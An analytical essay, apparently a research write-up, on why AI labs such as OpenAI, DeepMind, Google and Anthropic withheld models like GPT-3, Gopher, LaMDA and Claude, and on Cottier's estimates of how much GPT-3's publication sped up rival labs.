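Labs that wanted attention sometimes still held back results and models. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 about seven months before it published the paper, and DeepMind did not announce Gopher for a year. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not launch it until March 2023. People at OpenAI and Anthropic have since said that they waited partly to avoid speeding up AI or starting a race. A lab that gives up publicity for this reason provides better evidence that it believes AI is dangerous than one that only writes about the danger.

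Labs also have reasons other than fear of a race to withhold results, and they seldom explain their reasons fully. Outsiders can partly distinguish these motives by looking at which results a lab withholds and when it releases them.

| Motive | What the lab would hide | What it could still show | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a race | The result and the method | Safety research | When another lab has shown the same thing |
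| Fear of misuse | The weights, and unsupervised access | The paper | When it has safeguards, or similar models are public |
| Reputation | Anything the public could try and complain about | The paper | When having no product looks worse than having a flawed one |
| Commercial secrecy | The method and training details | The product | When rivals have found the method themselves |

A lab can have several motives for withholding a result. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2, but it was also reacting to Google's progress.

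### GPT-3's late and dull paper

Cameron, the senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed about GPT-2, also told him that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out". Cameron said OpenAI delayed the paper partly because of "AGI stuff", but did not explain the phrase. Shevlane connects it with a common worry among people concerned about AGI that developers will build it before anyone knows how to do so safely. If Cameron meant this, OpenAI feared faster progress in general more than a race with any particular lab.

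Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. He allows three months for testing the model and writing up the results, which leaves four months of avoidable delay. He has little confidence in these figures, but they fit Cameron's recollection that colleagues proposed an internal interface to the lab's bigger models around January 2020.

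Cameron did not think the delay achieved much: "it's months, it doesn't really count". He also found it stressful, because another lab might have published first and taken the credit. OpenAI's fear of competitors therefore limited a delay meant to slow the field down. Nobody announced a comparable model for about a year after the paper, so OpenAI could probably have waited longer, although it could not have known that.

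The delay also covered only part of what OpenAI knew. In January 2020 its researchers published their scaling laws, which Cottier calls arguably the key insight behind GPT-3. He thinks a lab that already had models of GPT-2's size might just have managed to build and publish its own GPT-3 by May, with two months to prepare, one to train and one to test the model and write the paper. Publishing the scaling laws while holding back GPT-3 makes sense if OpenAI expected the model to persuade more people than the laws would, but possibly nobody considered the two decisions together.

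When OpenAI did publish, it tried to make the paper boring. Cameron described "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis from several disciplines. The paper discussed the model's weaknesses and gave little prominence to samples of its writing, which would have been the easiest way for readers to see what the model could do. A lab worried only about misuse would have had little reason to write this way, since reading lively samples doesn't let anyone misuse a model. The paper's style is therefore better evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid exciting other developers than the delay is.

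### How public access undid the caution

OpenAI's caution limited attention to GPT-3 for about seven weeks, until users of the API began posting the examples that the paper had played down. Shevlane points out that different parts of OpenAI handled GPT-3 as a research project and as a product. The researchers wanted little attention, but OpenAI needed publicity to sell the product.

According to Cameron, the API began as an internal tool for speeding up OpenAI's research, because the company learned more about its big models when more staff could try them. Then people noticed it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had taken Microsoft's investment the year before, and Cameron said that showing it could make some money helped that relationship.

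The API helped OpenAI prevent misuse but added to the hype. In late 2020 several safety researchers left OpenAI to start what became Anthropic, and many onlookers inferred that commercial pressure had driven them out, usually citing the API as an example. This remains a guess, since the researchers had not publicly criticised OpenAI by the time Shevlane wrote.

Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, objected to GPT-3 itself, and a four-month delay would probably not have satisfied him. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most people had considered scaling up models silly, which had usefully slowed the field, and that OpenAI "just torched all of that". He called it potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done.

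Keeping the weights private also did little to slow the leading labs. Shevlane describes the cost of training GPT-3 as a "compute moat" that gave OpenAI time to control how people used the model. Cameron thought this moat was "tiny" and would last a year at best. DeepMind trained a comparable model within seven months. The cost held back universities and volunteers for longer, but they were unlikely to lead a race, though they might have given the model to spammers.

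### Gopher's missing year

DeepMind published the Gopher paper a year after training the model. Cottier again allows about three months for the necessary work, so he estimates that DeepMind could have published it nine months sooner.

DeepMind's reasons for the delay are less clear than OpenAI's. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher who had moved there from OpenAI, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, data and training code to limit the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier only speculates that the same concern explains the paper's delay. Even if Cottier is right, Irving was describing harm that could result from other people having the model, which is closer to misuse than to racing. Cottier also heard from someone at an industry lab that Google had probably delayed its PaLM paper by a couple of months, but he did not learn why.

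DeepMind's year of complete silence is what one would expect from a lab that feared a race. The silence probably had some effect, because throughout 2021 the companies that set out to match GPT-3 did not know that a better model already existed. But DeepMind then published a detailed paper, and a lab mainly worried about helping competitors would have kept it short.

The other large labs published their methods just as freely. For all nine models in Cottier's case studies, the developers described the design and most of the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how quickly the weights change. Finding good settings takes many trial runs. Cottier estimates that publishing all the settings saves a follower about 8 per cent of the total computing cost, or $440,000 for GPT-3, with a range of $68,000 to $1.6m. EleutherAI based the settings for its largest model on GPT-3's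 and may have saved about two weeks. Cottier thinks labs publish such details to follow scientific custom and to attract researchers, who want credit for work that others can check.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

In January 2022 Google published a paper on LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, but did not let the public use it. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer who spoke to Cottier, said ethical concerns were "the single most important reason". She knew this could sound like public relations, but believed all the managers above her were genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. Google was wary even of putting them into its internal products.

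Turc did not mention a race, and Google's behaviour doesn't suggest that it feared one. As with Imagen, the company told competitors what it had built and withheld only access to the system. Turc's account fits a fear of misuse, and Google's reluctance to use the models in internal products suggests that it also doubted their reliability. Google may have worried about its reputation too, because an established search company has more to lose from an offensive or inaccurate chatbot than a start-up does.

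Google's restraint ended soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By February 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), Google had been "stung into action" and was hurrying to release its own chatbot. The dangers that Turc described had not gone away. The simpler explanation for the change is that keeping LaMDA private became a serious disadvantage only once a competitor had a popular chatbot, though Google's managers may instead have thought that withholding a chatbot prevented less harm when millions of people were already using another one.

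### EleutherAI's stop at 20 billion weights

EleutherAI, the research collective that Leahy helped to found, released a model with 6 billion weights in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. The group never reached GPT-3's 175 billion. It may have stopped short of that size deliberately, since Leahy feared that OpenAI had sped up the field.

The evidence points mainly to a lack of computers. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a full-sized copy. One member wrote publicly that they had several times discussed the project with the person who ran Google's lending scheme, largely hoping to get enough computing for models with 100 billion weights. Even after the cloud company CoreWeave began helping, Leahy told Shevlane in April 2021 that a worldwide chip shortage was holding up hundreds of graphics processors CoreWeave had ordered.

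Leahy also believed that GPT-3 should be open, despite his fears. He argued that later models could be very dangerous, and that researchers without much money needed access to this one to learn how such systems work and how to control them. He apparently thought that OpenAI had already done the damage by proving that scale worked, so a copy would help safety research a good deal without adding much to the race. Some of his colleagues may have been more reluctant to speed up AI development. But the group was asking for computing on this scale, so it had not decided against building a bigger model, and what looks like restraint may have been a shortage of computing.

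### Claude before ChatGPT

The clearest case of a lab withholding a finished result for fear of a race is Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic first described the decision in detail in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. It wrote that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. MIRI and Conjecture had similar policies, but Anthropic also applied its policy to what it showed publicly, saying that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even when it published nothing about the method. Its example was Claude. After training the first version in the spring of 2022, Anthropic chose to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

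In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT. He said Anthropic did not release it because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" that left too little time to build such systems safely. After "someone else" released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to release its own. Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months", but that the decision had been very expensive because Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

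The two accounts agree on the main facts but differ in emphasis. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned that it did not want to speed up the field, then presented the decision as a choice to put safety research first. In 2026 Amodei made the arms race the main reason. Both accounts give roughly the same condition for release, that the public had already seen something comparable. Of the four motives in the table, only fear of a race would lead a lab to wait for exactly that. Concern about misuse is a weaker explanation, since neither account says that Anthropic was waiting for safeguards against it.

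The dates also fit together if the model of spring 2022 was not yet a product. Amodei called it an early version, and Anthropic must have done more work before launching it in March 2023, over three months after ChatGPT came out on 30 November. By Amodei's reasoning, Anthropic no longer had to fear starting a race once ChatGPT was out, so it probably spent much of those three months preparing the launch. If it had begun the same preparations in May 2022, Claude might have come out in August or September. Holding the model back would then have delayed a race by two to four months, in line with Amodei's "few months". It would have made no difference if Anthropic could not have launched before December anyway.

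However, both accounts date from after ChatGPT, when everybody knew how much excitement a chatbot could cause. That was far from obvious in summer 2022, even at OpenAI. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article in which Greg Brockman said of ChatGPT that "none of us were that enamored by it", and according to the same article, OpenAI nearly did not release it. Anthropic might have foreseen the danger better than OpenAI, but a memo or email from 2022 would be stronger evidence of that than an interview given four years later by the chief executive of a company that markets itself partly on caution.

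Anthropic's founders had particular reason to fear a demonstration, because some of them had made the most influential one. The company says that members of its founding team discovered the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3. They had seen what followed when a lab published such a result, and how the release of the API undid OpenAI's attempt to publish it quietly.

### Critics and a rumour

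Soon after Anthropic published its statement, readers on an online forum argued about how much credit the company deserved. One defender pointed out that releasing Claude before ChatGPT would probably have brought it a lot of investment and publicity, and that start-ups normally take such opportunities. A critic agreed that the restraint was impressive but thought that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that claimed to care most about safety, were still speeding up AI by racing each other. The critic also noted that Anthropic had written only that the gap between Claude and publicly available models was smaller. If Claude was still ahead, releasing it would have raised the standard that others had to meet.

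Another commenter claimed that before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI employees had found out what Claude could do. The commenter's best guess, with about 30 per cent confidence, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there saw or heard about a Claude demonstration. The commenter gave no source for this rumour, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed it in the discussion.

Reporting on OpenAI's decision supports the rumour partially at most. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* cites people with knowledge of the company, who said it had planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023. Some executives then worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots first. They also thought that releasing an older model would bring in useful feedback. OpenAI therefore updated an unreleased chatbot built on an improved GPT-3 and launched it as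 ChatGPT 13 days later.

OpenAI already had this chatbot, so a glimpse of Claude can't explain why the company decided in November to build one. It could explain why the executives were in a hurry, but so could rumours about Google, which had publicly described LaMDA ten months earlier. No rival appears in the excerpted reasons. If Claude was one of the worries, Anthropic's silence may have made that worry worse, because OpenAI could not tell whether Claude's launch was a week or a year away.

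The defender replied to the rumour by ranking what a lab can do, from the least to the most likely to speed up AI:

- Build nothing.
- Build a system and keep it completely secret.
- Build a system that competitors find out about.
- Show the system in public demonstrations.
- Release it to users with plenty of publicity.

On this scale, a leak would move Anthropic from the second step to the third, still well short of what OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Another participant objected that a bad action does not become good because worse ones were available. Their underlying disagreement was about whether Anthropic should have built Claude at all. Anthropic thought it had to, because some dangers and safety methods appear only in large models, and a lab far behind the frontier could not study them. Its policy therefore limited what it showed but let it keep training stronger models.

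The policy did not cover predictions either. In the statement explaining it, Anthropic forecast a thousandfold increase in the computing used for the largest models within five years, and said many of its staff thought this could bring human-level performance on most tasks. Someone deciding whether to invest in larger models could learn a good deal from these predictions without seeing Claude.

### How much one lab's silence can delay

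A lab that keeps a result quiet delays its effect on rivals only until another lab shows something similar or word gets out. The gain is

delay = earliest of (rival's own release, damaging leak) − date the lab could have released.

Suppose a lab withholds a new system, and its nearest rival is due to show its own five months later. If there is a 40 per cent chance that news leaks after two months and prompts the rival to release at once, withholding delays the first public demonstration by an expected 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 months. If the rival is only one month behind, the delay cannot exceed one month, even if nothing leaks.

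News of unannounced work does leak. In early 2020 a journalist described OpenAI's next project as a system trained on images, text and other data using enormous computing power. Cottier thinks she probably meant DALL·E, which OpenAI announced 11 months later, or early work on it. At least two developers at leading labs also told him informally that people at different companies sometimes hear about one another's unpublished models.

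How much a leak reveals depends on the system. One participant in the forum discussion argued that when there is an obvious way to attempt a task, the fact that somebody succeeded is most of the secret, while a clever trick remains hidden even if everyone knows the result. Robin, another OpenAI staff member whom Shevlane interviewed, made a related distinction between GPT-3, whose scarcest ingredient was computing, and AlphaFold, which relied more on "algorithmic secret sauce". A rumour about a large language model is therefore more useful to a wealthy competitor than a rumour about AlphaFold would have been. The results that caused the most concern about racing were like GPT-3 in this respect.

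Restraint is less likely to hold as more labs acquire the same ability. If three labs each have an 80 per cent chance of staying quiet for six months, and decide independently, the chance that all three do is 51 per cent. With five labs it is 33 per cent. Amodei said that in 2022 "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful the models were, so Anthropic was not the only lab whose decision mattered. In practice, the decisions are not independent. ChatGPT's release removed Anthropic's reason for waiting and drew Google into the market within about two months.

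By withholding Claude, Anthropic mainly delayed public excitement about chatbots among customers and investors for the months that Amodei described. The leading labs meanwhile kept training larger models in private. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was already testing GPT-4, which it expected to release within months. Nothing suggests that OpenAI needed an earlier Claude release to start that work, or that withholding Claude slowed it down.

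Anthropic could wait because it did not depend on sales. It raised $580m in 2022, before launching Claude, so it could pay for research that year without releasing the model. The disadvantage Amodei described came later, when ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million users in two months and Anthropic had to compete for public attention. Waiting would have been much harder for a lab that needed revenue, or a public success to attract its next investor.

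## Estimating what would have happened without the demonstration

Amodei's guess that withholding Claude in 2022 gained the world a few months depends on a comparison with what would have happened if it had been released. Any claim that a demonstration shortened timelines needs a similar comparison, but few people spell it out. Cottier did so for GPT-3, in enough detail for others to repeat his calculations. He estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just before it came out, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months. He then used that figure to guess how much GPT-3 had sped up OpenAI's rivals.

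### How Cottier reached 11 months

Cottier estimated the expected arrival date in three ways and took a weighted average.

| Method | Expected arrival, in months after GPT-3's paper | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | | | 10.9 |

For the average trend, Cottier took the training compute of models published before GPT-3 and extended the trend line to GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The result depends heavily on which models are included. The line for language models alone reaches that level after 17 months, or after 9 if it covers only the recent era of very large systems. The line takes 33 months for AI systems of all kinds, 22 for the largest of them, and 75 for a short, noisy series. Cottier's weighted average of these five estimates is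 25 months. The 75-month estimate has a weight of only a tenth but adds 7.5 months to the average. He kept it in the average but excluded it when he measured how much the estimates varied.

An average trend line predicts when a typical notable model would use as much computing as GPT-3, but GPT-3 was the most expensive language model of its day. Cottier called this a major limitation. Earlier models had often used about ten times as much computing as the trend for their date, so he also checked when the language trend would come within a factor of ten of GPT-3. The answer was late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to what he wanted to know.

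He chose the factor of ten by eye, and it largely determines the result. The language trend grew about 6.3-fold a year, so a factor of ten equals 15 months of growth, and subtracting that from 17 months leaves 2. A factor of three would have left about 10 months. Ten looks reasonable given past models. GPT-3 used about 14 times as much computing as the trend for its date, Meena, a chatbot model that Google announced in January 2020, used 11 times as much, and a translation model from 2014 used 18 times as much.

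The remaining figure, 12 months, comes from a researcher at an AI safety lab, who told Cottier that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier", but that it was hard to know for sure. This claim is about GPT-3's effect on rivals, which is what Cottier wanted to work out from the 11 months. He acknowledged that it is not directly about when people expected a model like GPT-3.

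| Change to the calculation | Months early |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Leave out the 75-month reading | 9.2 |
| Leave out the researcher's opinion | 10.6 |
| Leave out the average trend | 4.9 |
| Leave out the average trend and the researcher's opinion | 2.0 |
| Leave out the upper range | 19.8 |

If Cottier's objection to the average trend is right, GPT-3 was about five months early, but 70 per cent of that figure depends on a single offhand remark.

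The interval of 5 to 17 months is also too narrow. Cottier allowed an error of 10 months either way for each of the three methods. The combined error falls to 6 months only if the errors are independent, and he warned that they are not. If they all went in the same direction, the interval would be 1 to 21 months. His 10 months is also one standard deviation of the trend readings, which covers about 68 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution, not 90. Correcting both problems widens the interval to between about 5 months late and 27 months early.

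### A check with later data

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, has since tripled its collection of compute estimates. In its 2024 analysis, the computing used for frontier models, which it defines as the ten largest at any time, grew 6.9-fold a year before GPT-3. Meena used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At that growth rate, the wait for a model of GPT-3's size would have been

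12 × ln(3.0 / 1.1) / ln(6.9) ≈ 6 months.

Counting from Meena's announcement, that gives a date of early August 2020, about two months after GPT-3's paper. The slower rate for all notable models, 3.2-fold a year, gives early December, about six months after the paper. These figures are probably too low, because Meena was far above the trend and starting from it makes GPT-3 look less surprising. They still fit an estimate of 2 to 6 months better than one of 11 months.

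Meena also shows that one of OpenAI's main rivals was already training a language model with more than a third of GPT-3's compute. But *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes Meena as inspired by GPT, OpenAI's earlier series of models. If so, OpenAI's previous publications would still have had effects without the GPT-3 paper, and the estimate for GPT-3 leaves those effects out.

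DeepMind used more than 10²³ FLOP on later versions of AlphaGo in 2017, so a rich lab had access to that much computing power three years before GPT-3. Cottier thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend so much on a language model. A rival's success could change that kind of spending decision.

### Two estimates of six months

The 11 months measure how surprising GPT-3 was, which differs from how much it changed what others did. Cottier made two estimates that come closer to the effect on others, and both are six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months:

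- **Speed-up of rivals.** Knowing that GPT-3 existed brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months.
- **Time to rediscovery.** If OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken six months to find either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities. Cottier repeats this figure in his summary for Rethink Priorities.

Cottier based the time to rediscovery on the speed-up, so the agreement between the two estimates doesn't confirm either of them. He estimated the speed-up by starting from 11 months and adjusting it by judgement. He shortened it because Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, had not found GPT-3 surprising, and because leading labs had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans. If he had started from five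 months and shortened it in the same proportion, the speed-up would have been less than three months.

The time to rediscovery could easily differ from the speed-up. It measures how soon some other lab would have had the idea, while the speed-up measures the change in two particular labs' schedules. A lab that rediscovered the scaling laws in November 2020 would still have had to train a model, and if it kept quiet, nobody else would have learned anything from it. A speed-up of six months means that DeepMind would otherwise have finished Gopher in June 2021 instead of December 2020. The ends of Cottier's interval give dates of January 2021 and June 2022.

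Neither estimate isolates the effect of publicity. To do that, one would have to compare what happened with several different histories.

| Imagined history | What rivals would still have had |
|---|---|
| OpenAI never trains GPT-3 | The scaling laws of January 2020 |
| OpenAI trains GPT-3 but keeps it secret | The scaling laws, rumours, and staff who move between labs |
| OpenAI publishes the paper but offers no API | The result and the method, without the excitement of July 2020 |

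We can estimate the effect of disclosure by comparing what happened with a world in which GPT-3 stayed secret, and the effect of the publicity that users created by comparing it with a world in which there was a paper but no API. Cottier's speed-up combines the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the later excitement, which Irving's remark about DeepMind did not separate. The time to rediscovery is also based on a world without the scaling-laws paper, so it reflects the removal of a published method as well as the demonstration.

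Cottier considered whether a rediscovery might have gone unnoticed because a lab with a model like GPT-3 held back its paper, which would no longer look new, to do further work first. He thought this unlikely, since the extra work would probably have taken less than six months and nothing relevant appeared in that time. But DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for a year, which weakens this argument because it shows that a lab can evidently wait much longer than six months.

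Compute trends cannot settle the size of the speed-up either. Epoch AI finds that compute growth for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around the middle of 2020, close to GPT-3's launch. A lasting rush would have produced the opposite, and Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to language models having caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. GPT-3 could still have brought rivals' next models forward by some months without changing the growth rate afterwards. At fivefold growth, a six-month shift multiplies a model's compute by √5, or about 2.2. Cottier's compute estimates for individual models may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a shift of that size would be hard to distinguish from error.

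### Showcases that drew no comparable rush

People study GPT-3 and AlphaGo because so much followed them, so they are a poor sample of demonstrations in general. Several other demonstrations also got plenty of attention. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals in January 2017. In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, which had beaten professional players of the video game StarCraft II, and that April OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2.

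Rivals do not seem to have responded with spending on the same scale. Rahman and colleagues' dataset contains 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, of which 69 are language models. The two earliest are versions of AlphaGo from 2017, and none of the later models is a game-playing system.

However, the dataset omits ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which were direct copies of AlphaGo Zero, so it would not show imitation on a smaller scale. It also omits OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, so a rival could have matched either without appearing in the list. Libratus relied on game-theory calculations rather than a neural network, so training compute is the wrong measure for its followers. The dataset is evidence against a rush of heavy spending on game-playing programs, but not against a rush of small projects.

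Emails from Microsoft are more direct evidence of how a large company reacted to a game. After OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program won in August 2017, Nadella congratulated Altman, who replied by asking for about $300m worth of computing. Windows Central quotes Jason Zander's objection that the deal would have to bring in over $500m of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently. The win had impressed Nadella, but it did not come close to justifying the expense. Kevin Scott was still describing such projects as stunts in June 2019, two months after OpenAI Five's victory.

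These cases count against the general claim that impressive public results make rivals invest, but not against the narrower claim that they do so when rivals learn something they can use. By 2019 AlphaGo had already convinced most people that programs could master hard games, so they learned less about what was feasible from a win at StarCraft or Dota. Companies also had more to gain from a program that could write or search than from one that could play games. AlphaGo could therefore have had a large effect even though no rush followed AlphaStar.

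### Advances that spread without a staged event

The transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, spread quickly without any public match or product preview. Google researchers described it in a June 2017 paper. By the end of 2018, OpenAI had used it to build its first GPT, and Google had used it to build BERT, which analyzes text rather than generating it. Every GPT-3-like model in Cottier's database uses a transformer.

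BERT worried Microsoft more than any game did. Scott wrote in his June 2019 email that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of the larger version, "even though we had the template for the model". That version had 340 million weights, about a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Google had had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so by Scott's count it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. He could see the results in Google's search engine, which had gained 10 percentage points on a measure of question answering, and in Gmail's sentence completions, which he called "scarily good".

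Microsoft learned about BERT's value by trying to copy it and by testing a competitor's products. Even if Google had never published the BERT paper, Microsoft would have noticed that Google's search results were improving, though it might not have known why. A lab that adds a system to an existing product gives rivals some of the information that a public demonstration would.

The transformer and BERT show that an advance can spread without a staged event if engineers can use it and measure the benefit. They do not show that disclosure is unimportant, because under a broad definition a paper that reports a striking result is itself a capability demonstration. An argument for keeping demonstrations quiet while publishing methods in full would fail in cases like these. GPT-3's paper also gave engineers something to use, so it is unclear how much the publicity added to the model's influence.

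To measure the effect of staging, a researcher would need a list of results compiled before anyone knew what followed them. Suppose that 6 of 20 staged demonstrations on the list drew a rush of competitors within a year, as did 20 of 200 comparable results that labs published quietly. The rates would be 30 and 10 per cent, but part of the difference would come from quality, because labs choose their most impressive results to stage. No such list exists, and the quiet results that nobody followed up are the hardest to collect. Cottier, who studied followers of a single model, guessed that if his cases were unrepresentative, the probabilities he gave for his broader conclusions would shift by 20 percentage points on average.

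### Witnesses with a stake in the answer

Much of the evidence for a large effect comes from people who benefit from a dramatic account. A president can present a budget as the answer to a national shock, and a lab's founders can point to a rush as proof that they changed the field. A lab's critics also benefit, because a larger rush gives them more to blame the lab for. Journalists benefit too, since Fortune's account, in which an anxious exchange of emails set off Microsoft's investment in AI, makes a better story than months of negotiation that had begun before the emails.

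Other witnesses have reasons to play down an effect. Researchers who want credit for an independent idea will say they already had it, and employees of a large company may not like to admit that a smaller one surprised them. The two people whose opinions most clearly changed Cottier's estimate may both have been sincere but biased in opposite directions. Turc had worked for Google, which had little to gain from the idea that it had followed OpenAI, while a researcher at a safety lab may be quick to see signs of a race. Averaging their views removes the bias only if the two biases are equally strong.

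Statements that embarrass the speaker deserve more trust. Scott told his chief executive in an email that dismissing the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google had been "a mistake", and that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. According to Quartz, the email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, so Scott almost certainly didn't write it to influence later accounts of AI demonstrations. But he was arguing for a large investment, which gave him a reason to make Google's lead sound alarming.

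### Causes that would each have been enough

Even an honest and well-informed witness may be unable to say what effect one demonstration had, because several causes can each be enough to produce the same outcome. Microsoft's $1bn investment in OpenAI is an example. Scott was worried about Google's lead, and Nadella thought OpenAI's language work was promising. Sherwood News and Windows Central report that Microsoft also feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. According to GeekWire, Zander had seen another benefit in 2017, which was that such a large customer would force Microsoft to expand its own cloud. Microsoft might well have invested without any one of these reasons.

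Asking what would have happened without a given cause produces odd results in such cases. Suppose GPT-3 alone would have given a lab a 70 per cent chance of expanding its language work within a year, its own research alone would have given it the same chance, and the two work independently. With neither, the lab would not have expanded at all. With both, the chance is

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91.

Without GPT-3, the probability falls from 91 to 70 per cent, so GPT-3 appears to have added only 21 points. The lab's own research also appears to have added 21. Together the two account for all 91 points, but removing them one at a time credits them with only 42, which leaves out more than half of their combined effect.

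The right figure depends on the question. A lab deciding whether to publish should use the 21 points, because its rivals will continue their own research either way. Someone asking whether publicity as a whole shortened timelines should consider what would have happened without any of the demonstrations. If only AlphaGo, GPT-2 or GPT-3 had been missing, the other two might have had much the same effect, so adding up separate estimates for each would understate their joint effect. Ignoring causes that all labs shared, such as cheaper chips, would overstate it, because the demonstrations would be credited with growth that would have happened anyway.

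### Records that could settle a case

The gap test applied to the image generators can rule out a demonstration as the reason a project began, but it cannot show how much faster a project went because of one. For that, the most useful record is a rival's own plan from before the demonstration. Plans usually slip, so a fair estimate would be

speed-up = (planned completion date + usual delay) − actual completion date.

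Suppose a DeepMind plan from April 2020 had scheduled a model of Gopher's size for March 2021, and the team's projects usually ran three months late. Without news of GPT-3, the expected finish date would have been June 2021. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, so the speed-up would be six months. If the April plan had already aimed for September 2020, the same delay would give December, and the speed-up would be zero.

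Budget requests and chip orders could show which news mattered. A request for more language-model computing in March 2020 could reflect the scaling laws or inside knowledge of GPT-3, but not the GPT-3 paper, which was published that May. Changes in the amounts requested are better evidence than the reasons given, because managers seeking money have reason to cite whichever result is famous at the time. Refused requests are also evidence, and a list of successful projects would omit them. Zander's $500m condition, for example, shows how far the Dota win fell short of changing Microsoft's decision.

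Researchers would also need to know whether anyone had heard about the result early. They could find out from meeting minutes, messages between staff at different labs, and forecasts that employees wrote down before the paper came out. For GPT-3, the records most likely to settle the matter are DeepMind's and Google's monthly allocations of chips to language models from October 2019, when OpenAI probably finished training the model, to the end of 2020.
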